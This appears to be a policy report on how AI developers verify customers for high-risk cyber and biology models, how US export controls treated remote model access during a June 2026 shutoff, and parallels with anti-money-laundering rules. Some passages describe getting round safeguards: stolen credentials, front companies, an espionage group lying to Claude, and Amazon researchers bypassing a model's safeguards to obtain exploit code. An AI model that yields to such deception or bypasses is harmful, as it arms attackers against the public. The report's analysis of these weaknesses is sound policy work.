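| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | A specialist model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk |

Every tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. An independent researcher on a paid consumer plan can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic still lists its Mythos models as limited to approved partners, which suggests a small group of large companies. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic loosens the cybersecurity safeguards, but its safeguards against biological misuse are the same in all of them.

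Identity alone doesn't guarantee approval. In its October 2026 version, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other reasons for refusing an organisation, including a business outside defensive security and a risk that someone could pass the abilities on. Anthropic takes a more cautious approach to firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It also considers the risk that access "could be compelled", presumably by a government. (Checks on nationality come mainly from export rules.)

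OpenAI applies the same idea to biology. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a family of models for drug discovery and related work. The Discovery tier covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier supports frontier biology and requires an additional review. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, which is the clearest published case of a developer reducing its monitoring for customers it has checked more thoroughly.

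### When the developer can't see the text

In cybersecurity, OpenAI began with the opposite approach. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. But in its announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), particularly those on other companies' platforms, where it may have "less direct visibility into the user, the environment, or the purpose".

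OpenAI has since relaxed some of those limits. It still treats Daybreak approval and ZDR as separate permissions, but a ZDR customer can use GPT-6 Cyber after setting up Private Safety Processing (PSP). Customers can also get Daybreak Blue and Red through Amazon Bedrock with models from the GPT-5.6 generation. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6 Cyber cover only its own services, and GPT-Rosalind is not on Bedrock.

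ZDR customers, including security teams doing legitimate work, may also face more interruptions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI mainly limits access after suspicious activity passes a threshold, but for ZDR customers it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme to accept data retention, unless the organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. On Bedrock, however, only organisations with a retention exemption can join, because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags and says Bedrock does not yet support this for the programme. The bank would therefore need an exemption before its red team could use the programme through AWS.

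On the Google-managed version of Claude, by contrast, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to join, so they should assume Anthropic receives their logged text.

### The customer's customer

A developer that verifies a company building a study app on its model learns almost nothing about the app's users, who may number two million. If one of them asks for help with a nerve agent, the developer may have to choose between ignoring that person and cutting off the whole app.

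An app can send a pseudonymous identifier with each request. This code is always the same for the same person, so the developer can block it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies to use a hash, or fingerprint, of a username or email address. For visitors who haven't logged in, the app can send a session code instead.

If an app sends a code for each user, OpenAI can cut off a single person for suspicious cybersecurity activity, after warnings and human review. If it doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. For suspicious biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's code completely, and it cannot currently unblock a code.

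These blocks depend on the app's cooperation. A blocked person can open another account unless the app prevents it, and the app could give a favoured user a new code. OpenAI recommends the codes but does not require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the customer. Companies that relay requests between apps and developers also have to pass the codes on. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that requests without a code share a single identity for the whole account, so one person's violation can affect everybody. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models.

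Hashing also does not fully hide an email address. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. If two apps hash the same address in the same way, they produce the same code. This could help a developer connect an attacker's accounts, but it would also let the developer follow an honest person from app to app. An app can prevent both the matching and the linking across apps by adding its own secret before hashing.

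Anthropic has gone further with user profiles, which let a platform (here, any company that serves others through Claude) register each of its end customers. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can include the customer's name, country, hashed contact details and join date, and whether the account is active. It also shows whether the customer uses a product built on Claude or is a company to which the platform resells access. Each request can then include the profile's number.

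Anthropic doesn't verify these details, so a dishonest platform could invent them. For riskier abilities, Anthropic can check the end customer directly. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a link that the platform sends to its customer, who then goes through Anthropic's own verification. The profile records whether the request is approved, rejected or pending. This lets Anthropic identify a security firm that uses Claude through a coding tool, even if the firm has no direct account for that work.

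Profiles contain no prompts or answers, but they can contain confidential facts, such as a software vendor's list of clients. Anthropic keeps them until the platform deletes them, and ZDR doesn't cover them. If the bank buys its loan assistant from a vendor, it should ask whether the vendor has registered it.

### Rules for resellers

Both developers avoid most of this problem by restricting resale of their riskiest abilities. OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or building Daybreak into products for others, and directs companies that want to serve outside clients to a separate partner programme. It also limits customers' use of GPT-Rosalind to internal work.

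Anthropic's rules for security firms that use Claude to serve clients depend on how much access the clients get to the model. Firms can apply to offer a managed service, in which their own staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. If data retention is on, they can also apply to offer a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts. Each service or product needs its own approval, with a company officer's sign-off, and firms that serve clients without approval can be removed.

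These rules address cases like the platform that gave scientists access to Claude while a ZDR service hid their text. But they cover only the special programmes, so an ordinary product built on an ordinary model can still serve clients the developer has never checked.

### Ways around the checks

An identity check does not stop someone who steals an approved customer's credentials, because the thief inherits the customer's approval and the looser safeguards that come with it. The developers have responded with stricter login rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* required stronger account protection against phishing, and projects that use GPT-6 Cyber must list the network addresses allowed to connect.

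Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A thief who stole one of these keys at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average, whereas the thieves who attacked the French retail chain used one key for about three weeks. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will bar long-lived keys from this tier.

The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm, a lie that a check of business records could have exposed. A front company is harder to stop, because a state agency can register a real company and wait until it is old enough to apply. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can apply for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document such as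 a client reference, which a second front company could write.

Malicious insiders also pass these checks, because their employer is legitimate. Anthropic requires applicants for Red Team Access to attest that they run background checks, and OpenAI's biology terms refer to whistleblower channels, regular reviews of access and a named person who watches for insider threats. Developers largely rely on the customer's word that these measures are in place.

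Even after confirming who a customer is, a developer may face a hard decision about whether to serve them. The two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins for state-supported programmes could probably have proved their identities, their employers and a scientific purpose. Knowing the employers would at least have let Anthropic decide whether it wanted to help those programmes.

### What the checks cost honest people

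Neither developer publishes how many honest applicants it wrongly refuses or how many criminals it approves. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but also refuses 5% of the honest ones. It turns away 495 honest people and approves 10 malicious ones, so the malicious share falls from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 approved customers. But those 10 now have a model with fewer safeguards, and whether the programme reduces harm overall depends on how much more they can do with it.

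People wrongly refused by a check often have unusual documents or little institutional support. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer reported that a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese did not match an account in English, and that the system then refused a second attempt with a passport. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the card and could not try again. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a developer asked whether a Russian passport would rule someone out wherever they lived. These are single accounts from people with a complaint, so they can't show how common the problem is, but under OpenAI's own rules nobody can manually override a result. Anthropic gives people several attempts and a contact form, and rejected applicants to its cyber programme can reapply after seven days.

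Face matching adds errors of its own. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found that many programs accepted the wrong person more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, commonly by a factor of 10 to 100.

Small firms and researchers lose more time to these checks than large companies do. A bank can assign someone to collect certificates, but a one-person testing firm can't supply the two certified testers that Anthropic's route for small firms requires. Its owner could still apply for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but it offers relief only to select institutions.

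The checks also create a new store of sensitive data. The company Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic, which can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them but does not state the period on its help page. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* noted that the chat service Discord had dropped its plans for age checks through Persona.

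ID photos collected to verify users can be stolen. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had breached one of its contractors and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. A business that insists on zero data retention to protect its clients' secrets from theft may still have to hand over images of its administrator's passport and face to be stored in a similar database.

### Letting someone else do the checking

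Anthropic already uses other organisations' judgement. A security firm can support its application with an accreditation from CREST, an industry body that assesses testing companies, or with full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. This saves Anthropic work and draws on people who know the field. But these bodies assess professional competence, not whether a firm might misuse an AI model.

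The US government takes part in the review for Specialized Access. It may know about front companies and foreign agents that no commercial check would reveal. But this would make a European power company depend on the US government for its access. OpenAI said in April that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted objective criteria and more automation instead.

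In 2024 a group that included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft proposed another arrangement, "personhood credentials". A government or other trusted issuer would check a person once and give them a digital credential. The person could then prove to any online service that they were a real individual with only one credential from that issuer, without revealing their name. Each service would see a different pseudonym, and the issuer could not track where the person used the credential.

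Such a credential would make it much harder for a blocked user to return under a new account, and the developer would not need to keep a copy of anyone's passport. But it could not show that someone worked for a bank's red team, which is what a developer most needs to know before it loosens a safeguard. A business version could certify the employer and the job, so that a firm approved once would not have to apply again to every developer. An issuer's mistake would then affect every developer too, and a small firm wrongly refused could lose access to all of them at once.

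## How export controls treat remote access

Developers' checks can show which company holds an account and whether its administrator has a valid passport, but US export controls can depend on the nationality of every person who uses a model. In June 2026 Anthropic had no way to determine every user's nationality, so it switched off two models for everyone.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

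The Export Administration Regulations restrict the sale abroad of American goods and software that have both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences. The regulations also control "technology", which means information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as engineering drawings. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports technology when it sends it out of the country or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS calls the second case a "deemed export", because the law treats the information as going to the person's home country. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a copy of a companion rule, letting a foreign person see something counts as a release if it reveals technology. US permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's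 *Deemed Exports*.

### How encrypted files can cross a border

Under these definitions, a company could export data unintentionally by storing it in the cloud. Suppose an aircraft parts maker in Ohio backs up its drawings with a cloud company. The cloud company may keep one copy in Dublin and employ administrators from a dozen countries, and the parts maker would have to know this to tell whether it had exported the drawings.

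BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) solved this for encrypted data. According to BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, a company that sends or stores technology or software is not exporting it if four conditions hold:

- The data is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or works at least as well.
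- The company does not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

Under these rules, end-to-end encryption means that data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, who may be the same person, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The parts maker can therefore encrypt its drawings in Ohio, keep the key and upload the files. The cloud company can copy them to Dublin, and an administrator of any nationality can handle them, because access to the encrypted files does not count as a release. The cloud company does not need to know what the files are to comply, as long as it cannot read them.

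If the parts maker gives a foreign colleague the key, knowing that the colleague will use it to open drawings that need a licence, the parts maker needs the same licence to share the key as it would to share the drawings.

BIS loosened its first draft after companies objected that their own systems decrypt and re-encrypt data in transit, for instance to scan it for viruses. The final rule allows this inside the sender's or recipient's own "security boundary", provided the boundary lies within one country and no outsider can see the decrypted data. The separate rules for weapons exports contain a parallel exemption.

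### Why the exemption does not fit a model

Suppose the parts maker now wants a model to check its drawings for errors. The model needs readable input, so the developer or cloud platform has to decrypt the files. The exemption no longer applies, because a third party then has the means of decryption.

The request is still not an export if machines in the United States process the drawings and no foreign person sees them. But without the exemption, the parts maker has to consider where the drawings are processed and who sees them. A platform that processes requests in several regions might send the drawings abroad. If the developer keeps the text for misuse monitoring and a Canadian reviewer opens a flagged exchange, that could be a deemed export. The release rule covers any act that causes a release, so the parts maker might need a licence for a reviewer it does not know about. Such a company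 has its own reason to ask for zero data retention (ZDR), or for a promise that only American reviewers will see its text.

Confidential computing might avoid this problem. The customer's key would go only to a program in protected hardware, and a lawyer could argue that the program sits inside the customer's security boundary, so no third party can read the data. But BIS had virus scanners and private networks in mind when it explained the rule in 2016, so a careful company would ask BIS for an opinion before relying on this argument.

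### Why cloud companies did not have to ask

BIS had already taken a relaxed view of rented computing power, even where nothing was encrypted. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality either. In a second opinion, BIS said that cloud companies need no deemed-export licences for the foreign administrators who maintain their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). In a third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that a foreigner's use of software on an American server, without downloading it, is not an export of software. The software industry came to rely on these opinions. When BIS considered restricting remote access to AI chips,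 the trade group BSA (2023) cited them in its comments.

The 2009 letter included an exception under which an American company may not knowingly help with missile work in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even by providing a service that the regulations don't otherwise restrict. A company counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that it is helping with such work.

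A developer that monitors for misuse is therefore more likely to have to act than a cloud company that never looks at its customers' work and so seldom knows what they are doing. The developer's reviewers may learn from flagged prompts that a customer is designing a missile, and the developer then has to act. A company also can't safely ignore warnings it already has. In 2025 BIS accused Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips, of having "reason to know" that a Chinese customer was an alias for a military university on a US trade blacklist. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

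### Attempts to make providers identify their customers

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Officials and members of Congress have since tried several ways to close this gap.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and foreign resellers of their services, collect and check each foreign customer's name, address and payment details and find out who owned the customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered computing on which customers run software they choose, so a developer that only sells answers from its model would probably have fallen outside it. Commerce had not made the rule final when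 the Biden administration left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the AI training requirement.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The United States and 18 close allies got easier terms, while countries under an arms embargo faced a presumption of refusal. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that cloud companies buying chips under the rule's main exemption had to certify that they would not rent out enough computing power to train such a model to any company with headquarters, or a parent, outside the United States and those allies. The rule also directed providers to be suspicious when a subsidiary in an allied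 country, with a parent elsewhere, asked them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, it issued guidance on the remaining controls, warning that a company might need a licence if it knew that its chips would be used to train AI models for customers from embargoed countries and that those models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not require providers to identify every customer, but it gave them less excuse for ignoring suspicious ones.

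In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for exports of some advanced chips to China, moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants had to meet conditions on security, testing and production. One condition required the buyer to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. In effect, a Chinese data centre would have to run identity checks for the US government, which would struggle to confirm that it was doing so.

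Congress has tried to give Commerce clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export-control law to remote use of controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, but would not require anyone to identify a customer. Josh Gottheimer, one of its two sponsors, said adversaries could not be allowed to get round controls by "renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

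BIS then acted without waiting for the Senate, and its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, an embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". Perkins Coie equated 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips.

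The new rule attaches its condition to the physical chip, which BIS has long controlled, rather than calling remote use an export. A data centre that later starts renting to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS (2026) said it wanted to bring remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

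To comply, a data centre needs to know who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing power the customer uses. It can learn the first from company registers and the second from its own bills, without looking at what the customer computes. It is less clear whether selling answers from a model also counts as providing computing power, so developers have good reason to ask BIS during the comment period.

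The November rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. By then the government had restricted access to two models by other means.

### June 2026 by date

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

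On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, got his last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later.

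The government's reasons were disputed at once. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted on 15 June that a group of cybersecurity experts had written to ask the government to reverse its decision. Hoefer also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with it.

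On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which applied only to Mythos 5. It removed the licence requirement for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, which most customers had been using, remained switched off.

On the same day, another developer limited its newest models to "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in this way. No one has said that customers in such a preview had to share their prompts with the government, but the government was told who they were.

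Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce can send one without the public notice and comment that a general rule usually requires. According to Mayer Brown, the letter of 12 June rested on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations also let BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

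Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these powers reached so far. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some controlled item, and BIS did not specify in the letter which item the models were required for. Even the Diffusion Rule had controlled a model's weights, not its use. BIS also treated answering a foreigner's request as a release, although its three opinions on cloud computing, still on its website, suggested otherwise. The pending bill also suggested that Commerce lacked the power, since Congress would hardly need to grant one that Commerce already had. The Senate version's sponsors had said in December that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Finally, a power aimed at military intelligence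 in named countries had been used to impose a ban on every foreign person in the world.

The government's position has some support. The 2014 opinion ruled out an export of software but added that there "may be export of technology in this context". If a model writes out controlled information for a foreign user, the answer could be an export, wherever the model runs. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. However, the argument that answers can be exports would support blocking only particular kinds of answer, and the June letter blocked all of them.

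The controls ended before any court settled the matter. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers, while Anthropic negotiated.

Hoefer sees a policy choice behind the legal one, between restricting a model only when it adds to what adversaries can already do and restricting any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depended on the first standard. The company tested the bypass on other models and found that several less capable ones, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. One argument for the second standard is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do. But it could cover nearly every leading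 model, and customers would then face this kind of interruption much more often.

### What changed in eighteen days

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding work. Anthropic did not solve the problem of nationality. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, called both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the government's testing of the new classifier probably mattered more than the classifier itself.

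Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, let officials run their own tests, and set aside computing power for joint research. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The rating would depend on how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the Amazon finding was minor.

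Anthropic's commitment to notify the government quickly about significant misuse patterns and jailbreaks bears directly on data sovereignty. Anthropic did not promise to hand over customers' text. But developers find such patterns by monitoring for misuse, so customers have reason to ask whether a notice could name them.

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, Anthropic could obey a similar order by cutting off only some users. It would also hold more sensitive personal data, even for customers with ZDR.

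### Why Anthropic could not tell users apart

Suppose the bank with the loan assistant has 2,000 loan officers, 100 of whom are foreign nationals. The bank has their nationalities in its personnel files, but Anthropic sees only the bank's credentials. To obey the directive precisely, Anthropic would have had to ask the bank on a Friday evening to block those 100 people, trust that it had done so, and do the same with every other business customer.

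A passport check would not have been enough either, because a Canadian with US permanent residence does not count as a foreign person under the ordinary rule. Anthropic would have needed immigration papers too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that foreign employees may also use a model through internal tools or automated agents that call it on their own, without logging in to the model or knowing it is there.

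The various rules and proposals differ mainly in what they expect a provider to find out.

| Measure | What the provider has to find out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BIS opinion, 2009 | Nothing, though it must act on what it knows about certain weapons work | Still on BIS's website in June 2026 |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Who each foreign customer is and who owns it | Not final when the administration changed |
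| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Where a customer's parent company is, and whether the customer is training a very large model | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly removed in November 2026 |
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Whether each user is a foreign person | Lifted on 30 June |
| Second letter, 26 June 2026 | Whether the customer is on a government list | Unnecessary after 30 June |
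| BIS rule on data centres, November 2026 | Where a customer's ultimate parent is, and how much computing power it uses | In force |

Only the directive of 12 June depended on who the individual user was, which a provider that serves businesses rarely knows. The letter of 26 June worked because it named organisations and accepted their foreign employees too. A government that wants a developer to exclude only some customers has to use a test that the developer can apply. Otherwise the developer will cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

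### What buyers took from it

Businesses outside the United States learned that their access depended on a government they don't vote for. HSF Kramer wrote that the episode raised real concerns about "how and whether" these businesses should rely on American AI. Legion said its business suffered significantly when its Canadian teams lost access. According to Reiners, the shutoff added to European demand for home-grown AI.

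Stronger privacy terms would not have helped them, because a customer that stores every log itself still loses the model when the developer withdraws it. Hosting the model abroad would not necessarily have helped either, because the licence requirement also covered transfers between foreign countries and within a single country. A European cloud company running an American model would therefore have faced the same restriction under US rules.

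American companies lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every system that could call the two models, including any that switches to the newest model automatically, and to record when they cut each one off and what replaced it. Customers could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, and those that had already tested it could have switched fastest. To protect itself against an order covering all of a developer's models, a company abroad would need a model from a company outside American jurisdiction, or one whose weights it already holds.

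## How anti-money-laundering rules handle the same conflict

Banks faced a conflict between privacy and monitoring long before AI developers did. Their customers expect secrecy, but governments expect banks to notice money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. US law requires banks to monitor their customers and report suspicions to the government without telling the people they report.

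### How banks came to watch their customers

Bank secrecy has had legal exceptions for at least a century. In 1924 an English court heard the case of a customer named Tournier, whose bank manager had told Tournier's employer that he was paying a bookmaker. The judges held that a bank must keep its customers' affairs confidential unless the law, the public interest or the bank's own interests require disclosure, or the customer agrees to it.

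The US Congress widened the first of these exceptions with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash payments. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974. Two years later it ruled that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in a bank's records, because they gave the information to the bank themselves. Congress partly reversed that ruling in 1978 by requiring federal agencies, in most cases, to make a formal legal demand for records and notify the customer.

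In 1992 Congress let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions as well as large ones, and in 2001 the Patriot Act added stricter identity checks. Over about thirty years, banks went from keeping records to judging their customers' behaviour.

### One suspicious payment

When a furniture importer opens an account at a US bank, the bank collects and verifies its name, address and tax number. The bank also identifies anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company, and one person who controls it. Banks had to repeat the ownership check each time the company opened another account. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, has dropped that requirement and proposed in November 2026 to write the change into its regulations, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*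 (2026).

The importer deposits about $9,500 in cash on fourteen business days in a row, then sends $130,000 to a foreign company that has nothing to do with furniture. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so no single deposit requires a report. But splitting cash to avoid the report is a crime, and the bank's monitoring software adds up deposits over time and raises an alert.

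An analyst at the bank then opens the account's full history. The analyst may ask the importer for invoices, and most alerts end here with an innocent explanation. If the explanation isn't convincing, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, usually within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report names the people involved and explains what looked wrong. Investigators across the country can search for it in FinCEN's database.

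The bank usually doesn't have to stop the payment or close the account. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it.

Federal law protects the bank and its staff if the importer sues them over the report, although courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The law also forbids the bank to tell the importer about the report, which is known internationally as tipping off. An employee who does so deliberately can be imprisoned for up to five years. If the importer's business partner later sues and demands the bank's files, the bank can hand over the account statements but must not reveal whether a report exists.

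### Moving money for another bank's customers

Many foreign banks have no branch in the United States, so they hold a dollar account at an American bank, which makes payments for them. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the American bank is in much the same position as a developer whose model reaches people through another company's app. The American bank sees payments from the foreign bank's customers but has never met them.

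The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects the American bank to learn about the foreign bank's business, reputation and controls, and how well its home country supervises it. FATF does not require the American bank to check each of the foreign bank's customers. But payment messages must carry the names of the payer and the payee, which is more than most AI developers receive about end users.

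Under American law, the Treasury or the Attorney General can also demand records that a foreign bank keeps abroad. If the bank neither complies nor contests the demand in court, they can order American banks to close its account within ten business days, which cuts off its access to dollars. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced a comparable rule for customers who store their own monitoring records under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) or Private Safety Processing (PSP).

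The system depends heavily on the foreign bank's honesty. Between 2007 and 2016, the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank moved about $160 billion through American banks for customers outside Estonia, many of them high-risk. Danske misled the American banks about those customers and about its own controls. In 2022 it pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

Banks may also rely on identity checks that another firm has already done. FATF's standards allow this if the other firm is regulated and can supply copies of its documents on request, but the bank stays responsible for the check. Under the more lenient US rule, a bank isn't liable for the other firm's mistakes if the bank's reliance was reasonable and the other firm certifies its anti-money-laundering programme every year. Anthropic similarly uses industry accreditations to verify security firms, but without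 a regulator overseeing the firm or an annual certificate.

### Sharing suspicions between firms

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial firms tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Each firm first notifies FinCEN that it is taking part and checks that the other has done so. The firms may use the information only for a few purposes, such as deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report or keep an account. Firms that follow these rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing. They can discuss the transactions, but they can't reveal that either of them has filed a report.

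Sharing information helps banks detect a scheme spread over several of them. If the importer also deposited cash at two other banks, each bank would see only part of the total, but they could put the parts together with a phone call. Sharing is voluntary, though, and a bank has to suspect something before it knows whom to call.

A companion provision, section 314(a), works without anyone pooling data. FinCEN sends banks a list of suspects on behalf of investigators, generally every two weeks. Each bank searches its own records and reports only the matches. Developers could use the same method with records that customers hold. For example, a developer that found a piece of attack code could send the code's fingerprint to every customer and ask for matches. However, a dishonest customer could falsely report that it had found nothing, which would be illegal for a bank.

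### Records kept for inspectors

Securities firms have long kept their own records for a regulator that doesn't fully trust them. US brokers must keep business communications for at least three years, and must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that records every change. They must also have a senior officer or an outside company promise regulators access, so that an uncooperative firm can't withhold the records.

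These rules deal with the risk that whoever holds the records will delete them. Even so, many firms' records were incomplete because bankers and traders did business in private text messages that never entered the archive. Between late 2021 and 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined more than 100 firms a total of over $2 billion for this. AI monitoring records are less prone to such gaps because the provider's system writes them automatically.

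### Finding patterns without pooling the data

Launderers often move money through many banks, and privacy rules prevent those banks from linking the evidence each one holds. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, identifies this as a main obstacle to detection. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has run two experiments on the problem.

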